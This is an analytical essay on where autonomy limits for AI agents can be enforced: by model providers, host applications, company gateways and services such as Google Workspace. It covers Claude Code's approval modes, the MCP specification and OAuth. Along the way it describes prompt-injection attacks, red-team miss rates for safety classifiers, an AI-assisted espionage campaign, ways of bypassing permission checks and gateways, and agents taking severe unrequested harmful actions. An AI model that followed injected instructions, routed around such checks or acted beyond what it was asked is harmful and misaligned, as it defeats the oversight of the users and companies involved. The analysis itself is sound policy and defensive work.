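Ten days is also slow compared with an intrusion. In one of the later cases in Anthropic's 2026 report, an attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours. Stopping such an attack requires an automatic refusal during the task, when each step may still look innocent.

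Security researchers criticized the November report for leaving out the evidence such reports usually contain. Kevin Beaumont pointed out that it had no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as addresses and file signatures) that let other organizations check whether the same attacker has attacked them. An academic commentary, *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, made the same complaint. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research groups. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the campaign but asked which tasks AI had actually accelerated and how often people had to step in.

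Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further, accusing Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models "regulated out of existence," as quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Meta had released open-weight models, so both companies had a commercial interest in the matter. His accusation concerns Anthropic's motives and does little to show that the campaign didn't happen.

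The complaint about evidence is harder to dismiss. Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* argues that only AI vendors can see enough of how attackers use their models, which makes such reports valuable but means few outsiders can check them. The attribution and the 80 to 90% figure rest largely on Anthropic's word. The admission that intrusions succeeded before the bans is easier to believe because it does not flatter the company.

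It is odd that a state-sponsored group would use an American company's model when it could run one privately. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have built something in-house, and suggested that the group wanted people to notice. Alternatively, Claude may have been good enough to justify the exposure. If so, providers can see even hostile states' use of their models for as long as those models are clearly better than the alternatives.

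The method spread even though Anthropic had banned the group. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that every class of attacker it had investigated used the same operating model, and that publicly available frameworks reproduced much of it. Anthropic also banned the accounts in each of the new cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

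### Cutting off a whole application

A provider can also refuse a host application, which cuts off everyone who uses the provider's models through it. Cursor is a code editor with built-in agents that lets users choose among models from several companies. SpaceX, which had already absorbed xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying models to the editor, with a proposed cutoff date of 12 November.

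OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It also cited its responsibility for how customers used Astra, which it was about to release. Its contract with Cursor let it cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. Until the cutoff, Cursor would keep the models it already had but get no new ones.

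The refusal would have left developers several ways to keep using OpenAI's models inside Cursor, and OpenAI itself published instructions for doing so. Users could enter their own API key, install OpenAI's Codex extension, or connect through a cloud service such as Bedrock or Microsoft's Azure. With any of these, a developer would have been billed differently but would have had much the same agent on the same computer with the same local tools.

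The routes, however, worked only for local chat and agent features in the desktop application. Cursor's cloud and background agents, automations and command-line program accept only models that Cursor supplies. Some of these features are for work that continues while the user does something else, so the cutoff would have restricted unsupervised use of OpenAI's models more than supervised use. This was a side effect of how Cursor handles API keys, and OpenAI did not give it as a reason for the cutoff.

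Cursor could also have used another company's model for the same features. Engadget reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI served 5% of Cursor's customers, and that Anthropic said it would keep adding computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. The cutoff would therefore have changed very little about what most users' agents could do.

On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced an agreement that kept its models in the editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, reports that the editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. SpaceX therefore distributes OpenAI's most restricted model, even though OpenAI's refusal began with doubts about whether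 SpaceX would use the technology properly. The reports don't establish that this includes the full cyber functions.

OpenAI said the agreement contained stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs, but did not describe them. The companies did not disclose the financial terms either, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Clubic relays speculation about commercial motives, such as OpenAI's wish to increase revenue before going public. When the cutoff was still planned, IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) described it as making model access a means of competition.

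The threat of a cutoff may well have won OpenAI better terms. But because the cutoff never took effect, nobody learned how many users would have taken the other routes. A provider can also lose money by refusing, as this episode shows, so it is an unreliable gatekeeper when the customer is large.

Anthropic restricted third-party agent programs through pricing. A Claude subscription costs a fixed amount per month, and an agent that runs all day can use far more computing than a person who types questions. In January 2026 Anthropic began blocking outside programs that logged in with a subscription by imitating Claude Code. In April it told subscribers that their plans would no longer cover OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and similar tools. Subscribers could still use Claude in these programs if they paid by usage.

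Anthropic therefore did not stop anyone from running agents unsupervised for long periods, but it raised the cost of doing so. A provider can enforce this kind of gate without knowing whether a person is watching, because it can count the text it processes. The higher cost probably discouraged some hobbyists from leaving an agent on overnight, but it would hardly have discouraged a state-sponsored group.

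### How long a lead lasts

None of these instruments works on an open-weight model. Somebody who downloads the parameters and runs them on their own computers has no account for a provider to close, and no company reads the requests. They can also train the model further so that it stops refusing. MCP servers work with an open-weight model as they do with any other.

Open-weight models are usually weaker than the best closed models, which protects the gate. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models matched the performance of closed models after about four months. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

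If a provider refuses a capability that nobody else offers, the refusal is effective at most until an open-weight model catches up. Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level at the start of September 2026. If open-weight models trail by the average of four to seven months, one would reach that level between January and April 2027. This estimate extrapolates from average gaps on a set of tests, and the gap for a specific dangerous skill could be quite different.

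The practical delay is probably longer. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people would rent it or use a company that hosts the model. A hosting company could see and refuse requests much as any other model provider can. Models that fit on a personal computer are further behind. Developers of open-weight models can also decide to keep a model to themselves.

The delay could also be shorter. A criminal with a stolen API key does not have to wait, and the September 2026 cases suggest that many attackers don't need the newest model. Those attackers would only have to wait until open-weight models match an older Sonnet or Opus.

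A few months can still be valuable because companies could use restricted access to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers get a comparable model. But the model provider doesn't control whether they do so in time.

### Which refusals hold against whom

A provider does well on the first two questions of the enforceability test, except that it has trouble seeing what customers' own tools do. The third question is harder, and the answer depends on what the provider is trying to withhold.

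| What the provider withholds | Can it see the grant? | Can it refuse? | What the user needs to get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous functions of its newest model | Yes | Yes | Someone else's access, or several months' wait |
| A tool that the customer runs | Only as the customer describes it | Only by having the model decline | A misleading description or another model |
| A long unsupervised run | By inference from the pace | Yes, by capping or ending requests | A slower pace, more money or another provider |
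| Its models in one application | Usually | Yes | An API key or another application |

Any of these refusals may stop an office worker whose employer pays for a single AI service. A programmer can get around the last three in an afternoon but can't quickly replace the best model. A criminal who steals access to that model may keep it for a few weeks. A state can train its own models, although GTG-1002 apparently preferred to use Anthropic's.

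The provider's strongest gate therefore controls which model the agent runs on. It does very little to stop an assistant from deleting the wrong folder or sending a thousand emails overnight, because the provider doesn't grant the permission to do those things.

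## Permissions set by the application and by the company

The host application grants those permissions. Every tool call reaches the application before it runs, so the developer can have the application run the call, refuse it, or stop and ask the user. An employer that supplies the application can take some of these choices away from the user and add further checks between the application and the tools.

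### Allow lists, prompts and modes that skip approval

Claude Code is a good example because Anthropic has published figures on how people use its settings. In manual mode, it asks for approval before every file write and shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A user can add a command to an allow list so that matching commands run without a prompt, or turn off all prompts by starting the program with the option `--dangerously-skip-permissions`.

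An allow rule can permit much more than its author intended. The rule `Bash(python:*)` covers any command that starts with `python`, so an agent with this rule can run any Python script without asking, including one it wrote to delete a folder or send an email.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode a classifier checks each call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. An October update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that the mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on these plans.

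| Setting | What happens when the agent tries to delete a folder |
|---|---|
| Manual approval | The user sees the command and approves or rejects it |
| An allow rule that matches the command | The command runs |
| Auto mode | A classifier lets the command run or blocks it |
| Skipping permissions | The command runs |

A user can also run the agent in a sandbox, which limits what a command can reach rather than whether it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because the user has to configure each new capability.

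### What the specification asks of the application

The Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), the overview of the November 2025 version, says that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". This "must" is in lower case, and the same page gives the word its binding technical meaning only when it is in capitals. The *Specification* also acknowledges that MCP cannot enforce such principles at the protocol level, and recommends that developers build consent into their applications. The protocol could hardly do more, because a tool call carries no record of approval, and if it did, the host application would fill it in.

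The July 2026 version did not strengthen the rule. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists nine major and twelve minor changes. Several tighten how programs authenticate to each other, but none concerns user consent. The protocol's current page on tools still only recommends precautions, such as showing a call's inputs before sending it, which would let a user notice an email about to carry private data to a stranger. Akamai, a network security company, concluded that the revision leaves developers to build the critical security boundaries themselves.

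The new version also lets servers send interactive screens for the application to display. According to the release-candidate notice from Model Context Protocol (2026), any action started from such a screen takes the same consent path as a direct tool call. But each application's developer decides what that path is, so an application that approves everything automatically will approve these actions too.

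An application that doesn't want to ask about every call needs some way to tell which calls are risky. Servers can help by attaching four hints, called annotations, to each tool:

- `readOnlyHint`: the tool changes nothing.
- `destructiveHint`: its changes may destroy something, as opposed to only adding.
- `idempotentHint`: repeating the same call has no further effect.
- `openWorldHint`: the tool deals with outside parties.

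If a tool has no annotations, the application is supposed to assume the worst case for all four hints. An application might use the hints to run `searchEmail` immediately but show a prompt before running `deleteEmail`.

However, the server's author writes the hints and may be careless or dishonest. The specification, this time with a capitalized "MUST", requires applications to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A March post on the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives the example of a server that labels a tool read-only and then deletes the user's files. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, had asked how an application could use a flag it couldn't trust. The maintainers compromised by letting each application decide how much weight to give the hints.

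According to the same post, most applications treat installing a server as the sign that the user trusts it. The user therefore makes the important decision when adding the server, probably before knowing what the agent will do with it. This may be reasonable for the mail company's own server, but if a stranger wrote the server, the application may skip prompts based on the stranger's claims.

Annotations also describe one tool at a time, but the danger may come from a combination of tools. Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, encounters untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions hidden in an email or a web page, so an attacker who controls some of that content may get the agent to send out the private data. Researchers demonstrated a related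 attack with a malicious calendar invitation, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. The host application is well placed to detect such combinations because it has access to information about every tool in the session, while each server has information only about its own. It could, for example, require approval for every outgoing message once the agent has read untrusted content.

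### How people answer approval prompts

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because most of the requests are probably harmless. Users do push back on larger pieces of work, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, though some of those rejections are probably about how they want the work done rather than safety.

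Anthropic also ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers recruited through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior Anthropic was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. The testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic's counts imply the following breakdown.

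| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If Anthropic had required both the classifier and the tester to approve, it would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, so the human check added about half a percentage point. The testers also became less likely to reject dangerous commands during a session, rejecting about 17% early on and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

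The testers had none of their own code at stake, which may have made them less careful than at work, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic was testing a feature it wanted to promote. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier blocks harmless ones. Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, reported at least one block in about 10% of sessions, but Anthropic does not report how many of these were mistakes. Even with generous allowances for all this, 13.6% is a very low rate for a check that many people would regard as the main safeguard.

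Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded them and found that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for riskier work.

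Many users had already stopped reading each command. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules like the Python one above. About 62% of users had at some point skipped permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions off.

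Automated review also misses some attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate on ordinary work is probably lower.

In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks ten times each, hiding instructions in content that the agent would read. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the same models with permissions off, so the models themselves provided almost all of the protection. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol benefited more from review, with 19.03% of attacks succeeding under full access and 5.83% under Codex's automatic reviewer. Trajectory Labs had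 optimized the attacks against an older Claude model and did not test the safeguards in either company's own browser integration, so the comparison between companies is less informative than the comparison between modes.

An autonomy gate can aim to prevent harmful actions or to keep a person in charge of the AI's actions. On this evidence, the classifier is better at preventing harm, but for most calls it moves the decision from the user to a program that the application's developer wrote. Anthropic presents the longer stretches of unsupervised work as an advantage. Requiring approval for every call would restore the human decision, but the experiment suggests that many of those approvals would mean very little.

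### When the user picks the application

Claude Code's prompts are meant to protect the user from a mistaken or hijacked agent, but a user who finds them annoying can turn them off without switching to another program. Anthropic has added some refusals that a user's request does not override. For example, the auto mode classifier is designed never to approve sending the user's code or passwords to an outside destination. But the user can still leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

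Another company's application may have different rules. OpenAI's Codex has a setting that automatically rejects servers' requests for confirmation or further information. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026) recommends this for automated jobs where nobody is available to answer. A programmer could just as easily write an application that always answers yes, and its confirmations would look the same to the server as a person's.

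The problem is clearest with an open-source application such as the agent program OpenClaw. Its code is public and runs on the user's own computer, so a user with some programming skill can remove any checks its developers include and share the changed version. The developers could refuse to include a feature, but they couldn't stop others from adding it.

MCP makes it easier to move to such a program because the user's existing servers will generally work with it. Extensions are also easy to install. ClawHub's *MCP Best Practices*, a package of instructions that helps an OpenClaw agent build MCP servers, installs with a single command, so a user who lacks a connector can have the agent try to write one.

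Model providers and services can still refuse a user who is willing to switch applications, but the application's developer has no comparable power.

Defaults still matter for people who don't switch. The 62% figure means that 38% of users had never skipped permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. An application's developer can decide how much autonomy their agents start with. Anthropic's change of default in August probably affected more agents than any rule aimed at determined users could have.

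### How a company takes the choice away

An employer usually controls the employee's computer, work accounts and office network, so it can enforce settings that the application's developer can only suggest. Administrators can fix Claude Code's default mode for the whole organization, switch off auto mode, and add actions that auto mode's classifier must always refuse. They can also give agents more autonomy. Garner Health, a healthcare company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

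A company can also keep a registry of approved MCP servers and configure its applications to load only those. The entries need to identify servers by web address or exact software package because, according to the specification, a server's name may not be unique. If the registry approved any server named "mail", a stranger could get a server approved by giving it that name. Approval can also go out of date, since a server can change its list of tools or what an existing tool does.

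Companies can give each agent its own identity. *Agent Governance Is a Team Sport* (Heil, 2026) describes how some agents in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, can have their own Microsoft 365 account, a place in the organization chart and limited access to email and chat. If an agent uses an employee's account, the mail system's log shows only the employee. With a separate account, the company can see what the agent did and suspend the agent without locking the employee out. Microsoft also sells Agent 365, a tool for overseeing agents from Microsoft and its partners, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft turns Copilot Studio into an AI agent control center* (2026).

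When one agent calls others in Microsoft's software, permissions have to be set for each agent separately. Sharing the main agent with a colleague doesn't share the agents connected to it, according to Gomez (2026), who quotes Microsoft's documentation in *Copilot Studio*. This is inconvenient for someone demonstrating a system to a team, but it prevents one approval from silently granting several others.

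Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an official MCP extension, moves the decision about access into the company's login system. After the employee signs in to the assistant with a work account, the assistant asks the login system for a short-lived statement that the employee may use a particular server through that assistant. The login system issues or refuses the statement according to the company's policy. If it issues one, the assistant exchanges it for an access token at the server's own authorization system. The employee does not have to approve access on a consent screen.

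This arrangement requires the service to trust the employer's login system. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that an MCP deployment can cross several organizations' boundaries. The service must also stop employees from granting access to their work accounts themselves. Otherwise, an employee whose request the company refuses could connect the same mailbox through an ordinary consent screen.

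### A call through a gateway that holds the credential

With a gateway, the assistant can use a mailbox without ever having a credential for it. For the email assistant, a call might go like this:

1. The employee signs in with a work account, and the assistant receives a token that works only at the gateway.
2. The assistant requests the list of tools. The gateway returns `searchEmail` and `sendEmail` but leaves out `deleteEmail`, which the company has not approved for this agent.
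3. The model writes a call to `sendEmail`, and the assistant sends it to the gateway.
4. The gateway checks the token, matches the caller to a registered agent and applies the company's policy. The policy may depend on the tool, the recipient, or both.
5. If the policy allows the call, the gateway replaces the assistant's token with one for the mailbox and forwards the call to the mail server.
6. The gateway records the result and returns it to the assistant without the mailbox token.

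The start of the request in the third step could look like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: gateway.office.example
Authorization: Bearer token-for-the-gateway
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: sendEmail
```

The gateway sends the mail server a similar request with a different address and token. TrueFoundry, a gateway vendor, describes the same checks and token exchange in its guide *Govern Microsoft Copilot Studio agents calling MCP servers*. In *Connect Microsoft Copilot Studio*, a guide from another vendor, Aembit, the user completes a single sign-on and can then ask the agent which tools it has through the gateway.

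A malicious email that hijacks the assistant can't make it reveal the mailbox token, because the assistant doesn't have the token. The email might still get the assistant to send a message that the policy allows. For sensitive calls, the company can make the gateway wait for a person's approval. In a reference design published by Microsoft Tech Community, the policy system can allow a call, deny it, require approval or mask data, and tools run only after the call is allowed or approved. The company can send the approval request to someone other than the employee, such as a manager, and the host application can't answer for that person. A manager could become as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, so such requests would have to be rare to be useful.

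The gateway can therefore obtain human approval without relying on the host application to report it, which the mail company's own checks can't do. However, the gateway receives only the call and not the conversation, so it may not be able to determine whether the request for the email came from the employee or from a web page.

### Where the check sits

Permissions that look strict in a company's software may not apply to the tools themselves. In *Copilot Studio*, Gomez (November 2026) reported a test of a demonstration he had built for a conference. Three agents handled sales, finance and inventory, and a fourth agent with no tools passed work to them. The first three shared an eight-tool MCP server that Gomez had written. He gave four tools to the sales agent and two each to the finance and inventory agents, with no overlap.

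The restrictions kept the sales agent from retrieving a customer's credit profile and the finance agent from seeing inventory, regardless of the model's output. Gomez then looked in the server's code for the check that would reject a finance agent's request for inventory, and found no authentication at all. Only Copilot Studio's orchestrator, the software that runs the agents, had enforced the permissions. Anyone who could reach the server's address could call all eight tools with any MCP application.

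Gomez's test shows that the software will accept a server with no protection. The July 2026 specification requires servers to "implement proper access controls", but nothing in the protocol prevented this one from working. Gomez wrote the server himself for a demonstration, so the test doesn't show how common the problem is or reveal a flaw in Copilot Studio's own restriction.

There are two ways to close the gap. The server can check every call itself by identifying the calling user, looking up whether that user may call the requested tool, and then allowing or denying the call. OpenFGA, an open-source authorization project, describes this approach. Alternatively, the company can put a gateway in front of the server and make the server reject everything that doesn't come from the gateway. If the server still accepted other calls, its address would be as open as before.

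### Whether a shared format makes control easier

Son (2026) argues in *Governed MCP* that a common protocol makes gates easier to enforce, whereas most of the argument for unenforceability treats it as a way around them. Before MCP, each agent framework had its own format for tool calls, so a company needed a separate check for each. Under MCP, every application calls tools with the same method, so a single gateway can inspect all the calls. Switching to another application doesn't avoid the gateway, because the new application sends its calls in the same form.

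With 10 applications and 50 services, a company can write its policy once, at the gateway, instead of writing up to 500 different checks. In this respect, the standard reduces the work of enforcement about as much as it reduces the work of connecting applications to services.

The web header that names the tool, required since July 2026, makes inspection even easier. However, if a caller could write `searchEmail` in the header and `sendEmail` in the message, the gateway would approve a search and the server would send an email. To prevent this, the Model Context Protocol's rules for web requests require servers to reject a request whose headers and body don't match. The gateway therefore relies on the server to enforce this rule, which is reasonable for a company's mail server but less so for a server that the user wrote.

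A tool's name may also not give enough information. Microsoft's MCP server for managing Copilot Studio has five documented tools that cover 51 actions, and Gomez (2026), in another *Copilot Studio* post, found that listing items and deleting them could share one tool name. A gateway that reads only names must either block both or allow both. The new specification partly solves this by letting a server's author mark a simple argument, such as a region, to be copied into a header too, an option that the Agentic AI Foundation considers underrated. But marking arguments is optional, and applications may ignore the marks when they connect to local servers such as Microsoft's, which runs on the user's machine.

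Son built a much more thorough checkpoint into his own experimental operating system. Agents run in a sandbox, and every MCP tool call passes through six checks in the system's core, which the agents cannot modify. Five are simple rules that take about 11 millionths of a second in total. The other check uses a language model to judge whether the call is safe, which takes about a third of a second with the main model he tested. Son compared versions of the checkpoint on 101 test prompts, 37 of them dangerous. Removing the language model's check reduced the F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed dangers and false alarms, from 0.789 to 0.357.

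These results come from one researcher's small benchmark, and an F1 of 0.789 would still mean a fair number of errors. Son also found that six of 21 lower-level ways for programs to call the operating system reached files or other resources without passing through the gateway, which he discloses as unfinished work. This suggests that covering every route is difficult even for someone who controls the entire operating system.

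The argument holds up well in a company that controls the accounts. Suppose an employee installs OpenClaw on a work laptop. If it connects to the gateway, it gets the same permissions as the approved assistant, even though its own settings are more relaxed. If it tries the mail server directly, the server rejects it because the company has issued mailbox tokens only to the gateway. The employee would need to find another way into the mailbox.

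Other routes around a gateway remain. A local server that edits files on the laptop sends nothing over the network, and according to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the specification's authorization framework covers only connections over the web. To stop such a server, the company has to control what runs on the laptop. An agent may also use a service's ordinary interface without any MCP server. NeuralTrust, another gateway vendor, says in its documentation that its gateway governs only the MCP tools it publishes, and offers a separate product to screen an agent's other tools. An employee can always copy an email into a private assistant on a phone, although this is too slow for a thousand emails.

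A gateway can enforce a company's permissions only if the company controls the credentials. MCP's shared format makes the gateway easier to build. A company could have kept its credentials behind a gateway before MCP, and one that lets employees connect their own accounts will not gain much from a gateway now.

At home, one person usually owns the computer, chooses the network and holds the accounts. That person can install a gateway, which may be a sensible protection against an agent's mistakes, but can also remove it or connect around it. Son's design doesn't change this, because it treats the AI agent as the attacker, not the machine's owner. An owner who dislikes the checks can use a different operating system. A company such as Apple or Google might get further by building similar checks into its phones, since few people replace a phone's operating system. But on an ordinary home computer,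 a user who wants an unsupervised assistant needs only a model that will run it and a mail company that will accept its token.

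## How an online service admits, limits or refuses agents

The mail company can control the assistant through the user's account, which stays the same when the user switches models or host applications. People who say that the gate moves to tool providers usually have this kind of control in mind, but someone who writes an MCP server is also a tool provider and often lacks it.

### Who writes the server and who owns the service

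*GOOGLE WORKSPACE MCP SERVER TOOLS*, a page by the access-control vendor PolicyLayer, describes a server with 72 tools for Google Workspace (Gmail, Drive, Calendar and office applications), including one that sends email. Google does not seem to have written the server, since one tool's description attributes a missing function to limitations in Google's interfaces.

The server's author can remove the email tool, but users can keep the old copy, install somebody else's server, or have a coding agent write one. All of these servers need Gmail to accept an access token, so if Google revokes the token, none of them can send from that mailbox.

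A service can refuse in this way only if it has accounts to protect. A server that edits local files needs no token, and one that reads public weather data may not need one. The claim about tool providers therefore applies only to the owners of services such as mailboxes, bank accounts and code repositories.

Even these owners often know little about who is calling. Most online services use the OAuth standard to let programs act on a user's account without the user's password. Under OAuth, the owner issues each token to a registered program, called a client. If a server's author registers one client for all its users, the owner can cut them all off at once. If every user registers a separate client, the owner has to find those clients one by one. A company can also register the client itself. *Google Workspace*, a setup guide from the vendor SecureAuth, recommends this because the company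 then keeps control of consent and revocation.

### From a refused request to an access token

MCP's authorization rules are an application of OAuth. Suppose the email assistant connects to a remote MCP server that the mail company runs.

1. The assistant sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and returns the address of a document that explains where to get one.
2. The assistant reads the document and finds the authorization server, the system that signs users in and issues tokens. The mail company may run this system itself or use a separate login provider.
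3. The assistant identifies itself. The mail company may already have registered it. Otherwise, the assistant may be able to give a web address where its developer publishes the application's name and other details.
4. The assistant opens the user's browser and requests certain scopes. A scope is a named permission, such as reading mail or sending it.
5. The user signs in, sees what the assistant is asking for, and agrees or declines.
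6. The authorization server sends the browser back to the assistant with a one-time code, and the assistant exchanges the code for an access token.
7. The assistant attaches the token to every later call. The server checks that the token is valid, that it was meant for this server, and that it covers the tool.

The refusal in the first step could look like this:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
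WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://mail.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
  scope="mail.read"
```

The service's owner decides which applications to admit, which scopes (permissions) to offer, and how long a token lasts, and the user decides which of those scopes to grant. MCP requires a server to reject tokens meant for other servers and forbids it from passing the assistant's token to another service. Connecting an assistant to Gmail through a third party's server therefore takes two tokens, one for the assistant to call the server and one for the server to call Gmail. The third party holds the second token, so the user is trusting that party with their mailbox.

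Authorization is optional in MCP, which is why Gomez's demonstration server could answer anyone who knew its address.

Buildkite, which runs automated builds and tests of software, offers a simple version of the choice in step 5. Users who connect an agent to its remote MCP server pick either read-only or full access, and the permissions listed on the screen change to match. With read-only access, an agent can find out why a build failed but has no tools for starting builds or retrying jobs. Full access gives the agent no more access than the user already has. According to Buildkite, connections made before the change keep their old access until the user reconnects.

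Buildkite's restriction holds whatever the model writes, and even if the user moves the connection's token to another application. But the user can choose full access instead, so the restriction protects users from their agents but doesn't stop a user who wants an unsupervised one. Buildkite could remove the full-access option, though its customers would probably object.

Neither of the two settings depends on whether a person is watching. An owner could try to limit unsupervised running time by limiting how long tokens last. Access tokens often expire after about an hour, but many services also issue a refresh token, which lets the program get new ones while the user is asleep. If the owner stopped renewing access after eight hours, the user would have to sign in again. This limit is crude because it would interrupt supervised and unsupervised agents equally, but it works without any information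 from the host application.

### Google's rules for outside agents

Google has gone further than a choice of scopes and is setting separate rules for programs that AI models control. Because of the number of accounts involved, this is the most important example so far of a gate kept by a service owner. *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* (Thota and Calder, 2026), Google's announcement of the rules, reports that Workspace reaches 4 billion users and 13 million organizations.

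| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Google publishes a command-line tool for Workspace as an unsupported product |
| 1 May 2026 | Google opens a preview of its Workspace MCP servers and announces usage tiers |
| 24 November 2026 | Google releases the servers and the command-line tool for general use, with new terms for AI tools |
| 1 February 2027 | Google starts to enforce the rule on how agents connect |
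| 1 April 2027 | Google starts to charge for use in the higher tier |

Google first made access easier. TechRadar's *Google has quietly made Workspace apps work better with OpenClaw* reported that Google's command-line tool came with instructions for OpenClaw. The preview in May was more selective, requiring developers to apply for each project and wait for Google to accept it. Google's *New* (2026), the post that opened the preview, justified the usage tiers by citing the risk of abuse and of large amounts of data leaving Workspace unintentionally.

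Google's new terms, the Workspace AI Tools Addendum, supplement the terms of service for its programming interfaces. Under them, a tool that is an AI agent, or that an agent or model drives, "must use a Google MCP" (quoted in Smith, 2026, *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*). The clause mentions only the MCP servers, but reports on Google's announcement treat the command-line tool as equally acceptable. Conventional programs that don't involve AI, such as a nightly backup, can keep using the older programming interfaces, known as REST APIs.

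Google says it built those interfaces "for human-paced apps where a valid OAuth token implied user intent", according to Infosecurity Magazine. A person who clicked "send" in a mail program had presumably decided to send that email. An agent's token shows only that the user once agreed to a connection, perhaps months earlier, which is weak evidence that the user wants this email sent now.

Google Workspace controls agents in three ways. An outside agent needs its own type of OAuth client, so that administrators and users can distinguish it from ordinary programs, and the Workspace MCP servers reject clients of any other type. Existing rules against data leaks apply to the agent's requests. Some actions also need a person's approval. Mynavi News' *Google Workspace、AIエージェントの管理を強化 Gmail送信やファイル共有に事前承認* (2026) lists sending email outside the company, changing who can see a file in Drive, and editing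 data in bulk. Administrators set the policy, and agents can still do routine work such as drafting without approval.

So in the earlier example, the assistant could move a meeting with a colleague without asking, but it would have to ask before writing to a customer. This is an autonomy gate in the full sense, because it limits how far the agent may go without a person. Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* quotes Thota and Calder as writing that human confirmation has "to live in the request path". Google's confirmation prompts would still apply to an agent that skips its own.

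How much protection this gives depends on where the user answers. If the answer passes through the host application, the application can fake it like any other MCP confirmation. If the user has to sign in and answer on Google's own page, the agent would need control of a browser where the user is already signed in to fake it. The second design is much harder to defeat by accident, although the user could still approve everything without reading it, as most of Anthropic's testers did.

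Google records agents' actions and users' approvals in an audit log, and administrators can revoke an agent's access. A company could use the log to look for employees who approve fifty emails in a minute. Google plans to give individual users similar powers and to let them keep agents away from particular emails and files. It also plans approvals that expire after a set time, which would come closer than any scope to limiting how long an agent can run unsupervised.

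Some of the addendum's rules apply after the data has left Google. A tool's developer may not train models on Workspace data, and may keep memory indexes and user profiles built from it for only 30 days. Smith points out that an assistant with a long-term index of somebody's inbox would have to rebuild it every month. Tokens cannot enforce these rules, because Google cannot see a copy on someone else's computer. Google reserves the right to demand verification, such as an audit, but auditing every small developer is hardly practical.

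### Agents that keep using the old interfaces

Reports differ on what will happen to an agent that ignores the rule after 1 February. Smith, citing Google's documentation, reports that direct calls will still work within the quotas of the free Standard tier, even for a project that pays for more. Gerke's *Google zieht die Zügel an* and Playtech's *Google introduce o limită pentru agenții AI care folosesc Gmail și Drive* report the same limit. Infosecurity Magazine describes the MCP servers and command-line tool as replacing the old route for agents, and Help Net Security writes of technical enforcement, which could suggest that Google will block direct calls.

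These accounts are compatible. The contract forbids agents from using the old interfaces, the technical measure only slows them down, and Google may separately cut off a tool or suspend an account that breaks the terms. So direct access will not stop working on 1 February, but a developer who relies on it will be in breach of the contract and could lose access at any time.

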